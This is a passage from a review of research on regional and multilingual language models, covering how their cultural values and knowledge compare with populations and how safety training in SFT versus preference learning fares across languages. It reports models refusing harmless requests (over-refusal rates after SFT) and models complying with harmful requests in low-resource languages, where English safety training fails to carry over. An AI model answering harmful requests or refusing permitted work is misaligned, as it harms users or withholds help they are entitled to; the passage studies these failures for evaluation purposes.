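|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Airavata | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.69 → 0.70 |
| Llama 2 and Gajendra | 0.57 → 0.45 | 0.69 → 0.59 |
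| Gemma and Aryabhatta | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.82 → 0.74 |
| Mistral 3.1 and Sarvam-M | 0.81 → 0.79 | 0.92 → 0.87 |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that regional training displaces general knowledge without reliably adding local knowledge. But most of the score changes on Indian customs are small. Airavata's loss is equivalent to about two of the 46 questions and Aryabhatta's gain to about one. Only Gajendra's loss, nearly six questions, is large. The team asked each question 120 times and treats even Aryabhatta's gain as statistically significant, but repeating questions doesn't make the test broader.

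All twelve models did better on questions about American customs than on questions about Indian ones. The two sets contain different questions, so the gap may reflect bias or easier American questions.

The other test described social situations and asked whether someone had behaved acceptably. In one, a guest in India passes the salt with only her left hand. Mistral correctly judged this unacceptable, but Sarvam-M accepted it. When the 29 Indian scenarios named only the country, Mistral got 61 per cent right and Sarvam-M 35 per cent, barely above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. This is the clearest loss in the study. The paper says that every model did better on American etiquette, but in this version of the test Mistral scored 56 per cent on American scenarios, lower than its 61 per cent on Indian ones.

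Airavata scored only 41 per cent and Gajendra only 39 per cent, even when the prompt stated the relevant rule. A model that fails when given the rule has trouble with comprehension or reasoning as well as with Indian culture.

### Essays written with an AI's suggestions

Answering survey questions is very different from how people use these models, so Agarwal and colleagues also ran a writing study. They recruited 115 Indians online to write short texts about a favourite festival, food and public figure, plus an email asking their boss for a holiday. Of these, 24 wrote without help, 36 received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, 29 received them from Sarvam-M, and 26 from a version of Sarvam-M that was told the writer was Indian.

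For food and public figures, 92 per cent of Sarvam-M's opening suggestions were not Indian. They included pizza, sushi, Oprah Winfrey and Malala Yousafzai. For festivals, Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali, whereas GPT-4o suggested Christmas, but it described Diwali in stock phrases about joy and vibrancy. When one participant chose Indian Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue, which is an American Independence Day custom.

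Telling Sarvam-M that the user was Indian made all its opening suggestions Indian, but the stock phrases remained. The model could evidently name plenty of Indian foods and celebrities but didn't do so by default.

The team also used numerical representations of the texts to measure how similar the assisted essays were to the unassisted ones. The average similarity was 0.559 with GPT-4o, 0.575 with Sarvam-M and 0.578 with the version that knew about the user. The differences from GPT-4o are statistically significant but small. The paper does not report how similar the unassisted essays were to one another, so it is hard to tell how far the assisted essays fell short of that level.

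The writing study is good evidence that a regional model can push its users towards foreign references. It doesn't measure stance, since someone can write about pizza and still hold entirely Indian views on marriage or religion.

### How the models learned to be assistants

For these results to be evidence of what happens when developers rely on translated data and skip preference learning, the Indian models would have to be SFT-only, and the comparison models would have to differ from them mainly in having a preference stage.

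Airavata clearly meets the first condition. Gala, Jayakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Airavata*, describe SFT and no preference learning. They started from OpenHathi, a Hindi extension of Llama 2, and trained it on about 385,000 examples. These included 183,000 in English and about 50,000 pairs of English and Hindi sentences. The rest were in Hindi:

| Source | Hindi examples | Material |
|---|---|---|
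| FLAN-v2 | 65,228 | Older research datasets rewritten as instructions, translated |
| LMSYS-Chat | 37,422 | Conversations with 25 chatbots, translated |
| OpenAssistant | 16,384 | Conversations written by people, translated |
| Dolly | 14,880 | Instructions and answers by employees of the company Databricks, translated |
| Anudesh | 7,577 | Crowd-sourced prompts with translated answers by Llama 2 70B |
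| wikiHow | 6,055 | How-to articles in Hindi |
| Anthropic's preference data | 4,911 | Chosen answers only, translated |

To catch bad translations, the team translated each example back into English and kept it only if the result was close enough to the original. This removed a quarter of the chatbot conversations. Back-translation checks meaning better than the length filter in the Slovene project, but it can't remove foreign opinions.

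Airavata, in the last row, is an example of skipping preference learning. Its developers had Anthropic's preference pairs but used only the response raters chose in each pair, so the model was trained to imitate those responses but not to distinguish them from the rejected ones.

In the table, only the how-to articles, which make up about 4 per cent of the Hindi examples, have answers that came from Hindi text. These articles rarely express opinions on abortion or military rule.

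Airavata also fits the description "fluent but foreign". Human evaluators found its Hindi more natural than that of ChatGPT or GPT-4, although the evaluation used only 50 prompts and one person judged each answer. But an apology email that Gala and colleagues print as a good example opens with a word-for-word Hindi translation of "I hope this email finds you well" and closes with the Hindi for "honestly", a literal translation of "Sincerely".

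The other five models are harder to classify. Agarwal and colleagues report that Nanda and Gajendra also used machine-translated instructions, but don't say whether either went through preference learning. They say only that Krutrim-2 was apparently pretrained from scratch by an Indian company, and they don't describe the later training of Sarvam-M or Aryabhatta. The study therefore can't support a general claim about SFT-only models, because it can at most show how one documented SFT-only model compares with models whose training differed in many ways.

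Even for Airavata, the comparison with its parent doesn't isolate the effect of skipping preference training. The team compared every Indian model with the assistant version of its parent, which for Llama 2 is Meta's chat model, trained with RLHF. Airavata lacks a preference stage, but it also had continued pretraining on Hindi and used different instruction data. Any of these differences could explain the five-point loss on Indian customs.

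Agarwal and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that instruction tuning teaches a model to follow instructions but adds no new facts. That argument is not enough, because they counted unusable answers on the multiple-choice test as wrong, so a model that followed instructions badly would lose points even if it knew as much as its parent. This could help explain why Gajendra did worse on questions about both countries' customs. It is a less likely explanation for Airavata, whose American score did not fall.

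The defence doesn't work for values, because the later stages of training can change them. Ryan and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat leaned further towards American opinion than its base model did. Airavata's American lean could be smaller because it didn't go through that shift, or because its answers were closer to random.

Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of culturally grounded data, especially in pretraining. They argue that a small amount of translated instruction data can't outweigh a huge collection of mostly Western web text. This is plausible and fits the small native share in Airavata's data. They also note that Aya, which has a sizeable multilingual training set, still leans towards American opinion. But if an Indian company really did pretrain Krutrim-2 from scratch, that model's American lean needs another explanation, unless most of its text was Western too.

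The study is evidence against the idea that adding any preference stage would solve the problem, since Llama 2 Chat had one and still didn't lean towards India. Ordinary preference data may contain little information about values. Yao and colleagues examined 775 PRISM conversations about values or controversial subjects in which people had explained why they preferred some answers to others. Only 11.4 per cent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7 per cent mentioned helpfulness and 29.5 per cent mentioned accuracy.

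### Regional models in East Asia and Europe

Yao and colleagues made a similar comparison using Re3Culture, their dataset of answers from people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They put the same questions to leading general models and to five regional ones: LLM-jp and Swallow from Japan, EXAONE and A.X from South Korea, and SEA-LION, a Southeast Asian model developed in Singapore.

They also trained 22 versions of Qwen3.5-27B to represent particular countries, using SFT on 222 to 2,060 examples each. The examples came from surveys, synthetic conversations about culture, and the answers that native speakers rated highest in the CARE dataset.

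Asking the models to respond as someone from the country generally brought their questionnaire answers closer to people's, but a substantial gap remained for general, regional and specially trained models. The models' answers also varied less than people's. They tended to be closer to the answers of adults under 45 than to those of older adults, and closer to what participants thought their community valued than to participants' own values. A model that has learned a country's reputation, including its stereotypes, would probably produce the same pattern.

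The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the benchmark for a good match was a random subset of the same group of people, which will always resemble the whole group fairly closely. The survey-trained versions were at a further disadvantage because the team trained them only on the country's most common answer to each question, so they could not learn how much people disagreed.

In this study, a small amount of SFT on cultural data, whether from surveys or from answers that native speakers rated highly, did not turn a strong general model into a good substitute for a country's people. Like the Indian study, the study didn't compare SFT with preference learning.

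Danish and Dutch can also help trace the source of a model's values, because most speakers of each language live in one country. Rystrøm and colleagues reasoned that a model answering in Danish should resemble Danes if its values come from pretraining text, and Americans if they come from the later, mostly English training stages. Neither explanation fits the results in all three languages they tested. Five of their six models matched American values better than local ones when answering in Dutch, three did so in Danish, and none did in Portuguese.

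No model matched any population well, and the best scores were about 0.4 out of a possible 1. The strongest predictor of a good match was how consistently a model answered when asked about the same topic again. Random variation in the answers lowers a model's match with every country, so a developer could raise this kind of score by making the answers more stable, without bringing the model's values closer to those of Danes.

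### Knowledge of a culture in its own language

A more favourable result for regional models concerns knowledge. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested about 80 models in 13 languages on multiple-choice questions, some about local culture and some unrelated to it. Each model answered both kinds in English and in the local language.

The team treated the chance of a correct answer as σ(ability − difficulty), where σ is the function from the DPO loss. This let it compare sets of questions of unequal difficulty, which was a problem for the Indian and American customs tests. It then calculated:

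knowledge gap = (local ability − English ability on cultural questions) − (local ability − English ability on other questions)

The second bracket measures how much worse the model generally is in the local language, and subtracting it leaves the advantage of using the local language for local subjects. Krikri, a model adapted to Greek, scored 0.39 in the first bracket and −0.44 in the second, so its knowledge gap is 0.83. Of the questions it would get right half the time in English, it would get about 60 per cent of the cultural ones right in Greek, but only 39 per cent of the others.

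The knowledge gap was positive in 98 per cent of the combinations of model and language in the main comparison, and usually larger for models built in the region:

| Where the models come from | Language | Models from there | All other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (6 models) | Chinese | 1.44 | 0.74 |
| United Arab Emirates (2) | Arabic | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| France (3) | French | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| Europe-wide projects (2) | French, Polish, Dutch and Greek | 0.64 | 0.64 |

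These groups are small, and the two Europe-wide models showed no benefit. A large knowledge gap also doesn't mean a model knows more than its rivals, because the gap compares the model only with itself in English.

Of five models each adapted to one language, two Greek models and a Polish one had larger knowledge gaps than general models in the same language, while a Persian and an Arabic one had slightly smaller gaps. Zhang and colleagues attribute the changes to SFT, but developers made these models by continued pretraining or fine-tuning, so the study can't separate the effects of the two methods.

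The Indian study may therefore have underestimated its models by asking about Indian customs in English, but its own figures only partly support this. All six Indian models did worse on Indian customs when asked in Hindi. Four of them lost fewer points on Indian customs than on American ones, which fits the idea, but Sarvam-M lost 24 points on Indian customs and 12 on American ones.

#### Why values may not follow

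A model can learn about a culture without adopting its values because knowledge and values depend on different things in the training data. Any text that mentions a god or a festival can teach the model a fact about it, but the model's stance on military rule depends more on whether the answers it is trained to copy support or oppose military rule.

A model can even describe a population's views accurately without expressing them itself. It could correctly report that 53 per cent of the Indians in the survey saw military rule as a good way to govern, and still call it a very bad idea when asked directly. Training on an encyclopaedia gives a model plenty of practice at reporting such facts but almost none at giving opinions.

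Tests need to measure a model's knowledge of a custom separately from the advice it gives. In one sample answer, Airavata explained that Indians touch their elders' feet and avoid arguing with them because they respect elders for their knowledge and experience. This is a reasonable account of the custom, but it doesn't show whether Airavata would advise a user to obey a parent who disapproved of a marriage.

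### Objections to survey measures

Surveys let researchers compare a model with thousands of people, but they force it into choices it would rarely face in normal use. Agarwal and colleagues told the models not to abstain in the values test and calculated opinions only from the probabilities of the listed answers, so a model that would normally set out both sides of an argument could not do so. Bhatia and colleagues avoided this problem by classifying free-form answers, and the same model might have counted as neutral in their study.

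Choosing an answer from a list also doesn't show the reasons behind it. Yao and colleagues describe a Singaporean and a Chinese participant who both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation. The Singaporean cared most about accurate information, while the Chinese participant was more concerned with public safety and social order. A survey would record the same opinion for both, although they might disagree about censoring a true but alarming report.

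People's priorities also change with the subject. In the same data, participants put conformity ahead of self-direction on law and social justice, but strongly favoured self-direction in personal life choices. This may help explain why questionnaires only weakly predict people's priorities in concrete situations. When two values were at stake, a person's answers correctly predicted which would matter more to them about 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

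The wording of the questions is another difficulty. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that models tend to agree too readily when asked whether they support a policy, so they asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people and report the replies. This reduces the tendency to agree, but it arguably measures the model's knowledge of public opinion rather than the opinions it would express to a user.

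National averages also hide differences within a country. Yao and colleagues found that demographic groups within a country differed by an average of 0.306 on their scale of basic values, not much less than the 0.354 between countries. India has many languages and religions, so a model could match the national average and still represent few of its users well. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their opinion test also compares India only with the United States, so a model that leans towards the United States on it may be closer still to Germany or Brazil.

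The hardest objection is that resembling a population may be the wrong aim. Agarwal and colleagues cite three possible aims from earlier work: a model could present the full range of views in every answer, adopt the views a particular user asks for, or give each view as often as the population holds it. Their opinion test rewards only the last. A model that scored perfectly on the military rule question would tell about half its users that military rule was a good way to govern India. Many developers would refuse to build such a model, so a poor match on that kind of question may be a deliberate choice rather than a failure of training.

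## Safety tests across languages after each kind of training

Developers can reasonably disagree about whether a model should mirror national opinion on military rule, but few would want it to help someone plan a robbery, whatever the language of the request. Safety tests check whether a model answers requests it should refuse and whether it refuses harmless ones. A model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer, so developers can learn little about one failure by testing only for the other.

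### The same harmlessness data in SFT and RLHF

In an early direct comparison, *The Language Barrier* (January 2024), Shen, Tan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 on English harmlessness data from HH-RLHF. They also machine-translated the data into four other languages with plenty of text (Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five with little (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Mongolian). They first used SFT on the harmless answers, then RLHF with a reward model trained on the translated comparisons.

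To test the models, they translated harmful requests into each language and the answers back into English. GPT-4 then sorted the answers into harmful, harmless and irrelevant. The table gives harmful answers as a share of relevant ones:

| Training | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| SFT in all ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| The same, then RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% |
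| SFT in English only | 65.6% | 79.6% |
| RLHF in English only | 68.2% | 79.2% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

The paper prints 81.6 per cent for English-only SFT in low-resource languages, but its figures for the five languages average 79.6.

SFT in all ten languages lowered the rate of harmful responses by 20 points in high-resource languages and by 10 in low-resource ones. After RLHF, the reductions were only 11 and 2 points, so the model trained with SFT alone was safer in this experiment.

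Much of the failure came from the reward model. It picked the better answer 63 per cent of the time in high-resource languages and 49 per cent in low-resource ones, which is no better than guessing. Meta's chat version, also trained with RLHF, did much better, so the poorly translated comparisons are a more likely cause than RLHF in general.

Leaving out irrelevant answers also makes SFT look more effective than it was. In low-resource languages, only 25 per cent of the base model's answers were relevant, compared with 28 per cent after SFT. Multiplying these figures by the share of relevant answers that were harmful shows that the model gave harmful answers to about 20 per cent of all requests both before and after SFT. The additional refusals replaced irrelevant answers rather than harmful ones. Shen and colleagues did not test whether the models also refused harmless requests.

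### Why low-resource languages gained less

Shen and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to how little text in these languages the model saw in pretraining. The base model was about equally harmful in both groups of languages, so the gap appeared only with safety training, even though the amount of safety data was balanced across languages. SFT on English data cut the harmful rate in English from 86 to 43 per cent, while SFT on Kamba data left the rate in Kamba almost unchanged, at 75 per cent compared with 74.

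They also applied SFT to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further multilingual pretraining. Its harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than the ordinary Llama's in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the extra pretraining did not narrow the gap between them.

Translation errors could also explain part of the result. The same system translated the training data, the test requests and the answers, and it probably handled Kamba worse than Spanish. The pretraining explanation is plausible and would be good news for developers who can afford continued pretraining, but this experiment can't separate it from translation errors.

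### Newer comparisons with DPO

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods on an early version of Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. SFT on the preferred answers cut the share of harmful answers by 56.6 per cent, and SFT followed by DPO cut it by 54.7 per cent. Human raters, who were stricter than GPT-4, judged 57 per cent of the original model's answers harmful, 26 per cent after SFT and 31 per cent after DPO. However, DPO made the model slightly better at general questions. The team did not measure refusals of harmless requests separately.

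A study from October 2026 measured both failures. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, generated safety data in 44 languages, including harmless requests worded like harmful ones. They used SFT on refusals, helpful answers and general instructions, then DPO on pairs of answers that the fine-tuned model had written itself. These are the results on their main multilingual test:

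| Starting model | Harmful requests answered after SFT | After SFT and DPO | Harmless requests refused after SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, base | 3.3% | 1.5% | 13.5% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 8B, assistant | 3.0% | 1.4% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, assistant | 3.0% | 1.3% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B, assistant | 4.3% | 2.9% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 1.7% | 2.0% | 14.1% | 5.3% |

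Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced most of the reduction in harmful answers, which fits Google DeepMind's result for Gemini. Before SFT, the Olmo assistant answered 21.5 per cent of the harmful requests and the Llama assistant answered 15.9 per cent.

The first row is closest to a regional developer's decision, since it starts from a base model. Stopping after SFT, rather than adding preference learning, led to about 2 more answers per 100 harmful requests and about 6 more refusals per 100 harmless ones. The main drawback was therefore excessive caution. The false refusal rates are probably overestimates, because human raters agreed with only 65 per cent of the "harmless" labels. The gain from preference learning may also depend on training on the model's own answers, which the Estonian developers did not do.

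### When weak Hausa looks like safety

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, ran a similar comparison in Hausa. They machine-translated 10,000 English safety comparisons, corrected 3,000 of them by hand, and trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant. Gemini judged the answers to 500 harmful and 200 harmless requests:

| Training | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Language quality of refusals, from 0 to 1 |
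|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.6% | 0.02 |
| SFT on the corrected examples | 100% | 40.5% | 0.24 |
| The same, then DPO | 100% | 11.0% | 0.02 |
| SFT on all examples | 100% | 24.5% | 0.35 |
| The same, then DPO | 100% | 11.0% | 0.04 |

The original model's perfect score is mostly due to its poor Hausa. It often repeated words from the request or wrote something incoherent, and Gemini counted these responses as refusals because they contained nothing harmful.

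Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches the model how to refuse fluently and DPO teaches it when to refuse. A simpler explanation is that DPO may have undone the SFT. After DPO on the corrected examples, the model scored almost the same as the original on every measure, including helpfulness (25.5 and 25.6 per cent), and its published answers closely resemble the original's. The results are therefore weak evidence that preference learning makes refusals more accurate in Hausa.

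Another problem is that the automatic judge rated one fluent answer as helpful although the answer described dahu, a millet dish, as an animal welfare organisation.

A larger model from the same family gave very different results in another test. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant complied with 5 per cent of harmful requests in English, 25 per cent in Belarusian, 62 per cent in Yoruba, 88 per cent in Bashkir and 92 per cent in Tajik. The model, languages and scoring all differ from those in the Hausa study, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, when a study reports a refusal rate of 100 per cent in a small language, someone should read the answers to check it.

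Models can also be both less protective and less useful outside English. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without safety training on harmless requests that sound risky. The training made answers less useful in most other languages than in English, and it often protected users less in those languages too.

### The 2026 review and the English representation of harm

Largely the same team as in the Hausa experiment surveyed the wider field in August 2026. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, started from about 1,500 papers and kept 50 studies. They sort the methods into three groups:

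- Better data, such as filtered translations or locally written examples.
- Changes to the training objective, including several forms of preference learning.
- Direct changes to the parts of a network that control refusals.

The review doesn't pool the studies' results, so it doesn't show whether SFT or preference learning is safer overall. In a Hindi study, 40,000 carefully filtered translated examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones when developers used SFT and then DPO. Another study found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on a new language can weaken its safeguards even when the new data are harmless. This adds to the doubts about the safety training the Basque model inherited.

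According to the review, copying refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini backfired because some of them were ambiguous, which made them hard for the smaller models to learn from. Removing the ambiguous refusals reduced the damage. An SFT-only model depends on copied refusals, so it is important that they are clear.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, examined what happens inside models of 7 to 8 billion parameters when they read harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language, they took the model's average internal state on harmful requests and subtracted its average on harmless ones. The difference is a list of numbers, r, that represents how the model registers harm. They then calculated how much of the English pattern appeared in the other language:

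retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

The dot again stands for a sum of products. A share of 100 per cent would mean that harmful requests in Hausa push the model as far in the English "harm" direction as harmful requests in English do. A negative share means they push it in the opposite direction.

The published figures cover twelve combinations of language and model. The share was below 10 per cent in eleven of them, including six where it was negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27 per cent. Rewriting the requests to suit the local culture barely changed this pattern, so unfamiliar cultural references are probably not the main problem.

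Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They didn't change the internal state to see whether the model would then refuse. The models also split Amharic words into many small fragments, which may distort the measurement. But Mistral wrote a coherent Swahili answer to a harmful request, so poor comprehension can't explain every failure.

The study estimated that the models had, on average, about a 1 per cent chance of beginning a standard refusal. It didn't measure refusals of harmless requests or compare SFT with preference learning. The results mean a developer can't assume that a parent model's English safety training will work in the new language. The problem may be smaller in Slovene or Estonian, especially after continued pretraining.

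### What translated safety data leave out

A translated safety dataset carries over the original dataset's assumptions about what is dangerous. To adapt English safety prompts for Indonesia, *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) had to replace American social security numbers with the NIK, the Indonesian identity number. It also added harms that the English data lacked, including ethnic stereotypes, insults to local religions, disputed history and misuse of Pancasila, the state ideology.

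A model needs background knowledge to recognise other local harms. A Filipino example in Aakanksha and colleagues' data presupposes that the Badjao, an indigenous people, should not receive an education. A model could miss the harm if it didn't know about their exclusion from schools. Local slurs, extremist groups and atrocities raise the same difficulty. Native speakers classed 34 per cent of the prompts in that dataset as local, ranging from 19 per cent in Arabic to 49 per cent in Filipino. Translation can also soften harmful language, and the Hausa editors had to restore it by hand.

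Neuwinger and colleagues replaced general terms in translated requests with local ones and found that five of seven leading models gave fewer harmful answers on the main test. But when they kept the rest of the wording fixed, fewer than half of the failures appeared in both versions. A translated test can therefore give a reasonable average and still miss many specific problems.

Deciding what counts as a local harm also involves value judgments. The Indonesian guidelines expect a model to refuse to advocate regional separatism, and some users would regard that refusal as political censorship. The Hausa team dropped privacy violations and white-collar crime from its data because it considered them Western concerns or less relevant locally, though Hausa speakers might disagree.

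### Japanese and Indonesian models with local safety data

A Japanese project shows how much local examples can do without preference learning. Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues (2025), in *AnswerCarefully*, paid annotators to write sensitive questions and careful answers in Japanese. Nobody asked for local content, but 27 per cent of the examples included some. The team then trained LLM-jp-13B by SFT with and without these examples, and GPT-4 judged its answers to 336 further questions:

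| Safety examples in SFT | Harmful answers | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5% | 43.6% |
| 762 | 35.7% | 53.8% |
| 1,464 | 27.4% | 59.5% |
| 1,464, each repeated 16 times | 15.3% | 71.9% |

An acceptable answer had to be useful as well as safe, so the model couldn't score well by refusing everything. Its results on ordinary tasks didn't fall, although the team didn't separately test the model on harmless questions that sound dangerous.

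The Japanese study's 1,464 safety examples made up about 1 per cent of its training data, or 15 per cent counting repetitions. GaMS3's 459 made up about 0.2 per cent, which may be too few unless the copied conversations also taught it to refuse. The Japanese study didn't train a model on translated safety data for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from local content. The project later used both SFT and DPO on a 172-billion-parameter model, and NII-LLMC (2025), the research centre behind it, reported that the combination gave almost perfect safety.

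Azmi and colleagues found a similar improvement in Sailor2, a Southeast Asian assistant. They fine-tuned it on 2,014 prompts in formal Indonesian, with safe answers written by GPT-4o. Unsafe answers fell from 40 to 7 per cent in formal Indonesian and from 39 to 9 per cent in Javanese, which the safety data didn't include. Among 123 formal Indonesian prompts about local sensitivities, unsafe answers fell from 57 to 11. The team didn't test for excessive refusals, so a model that avoided every question about religion could have scored just as well.
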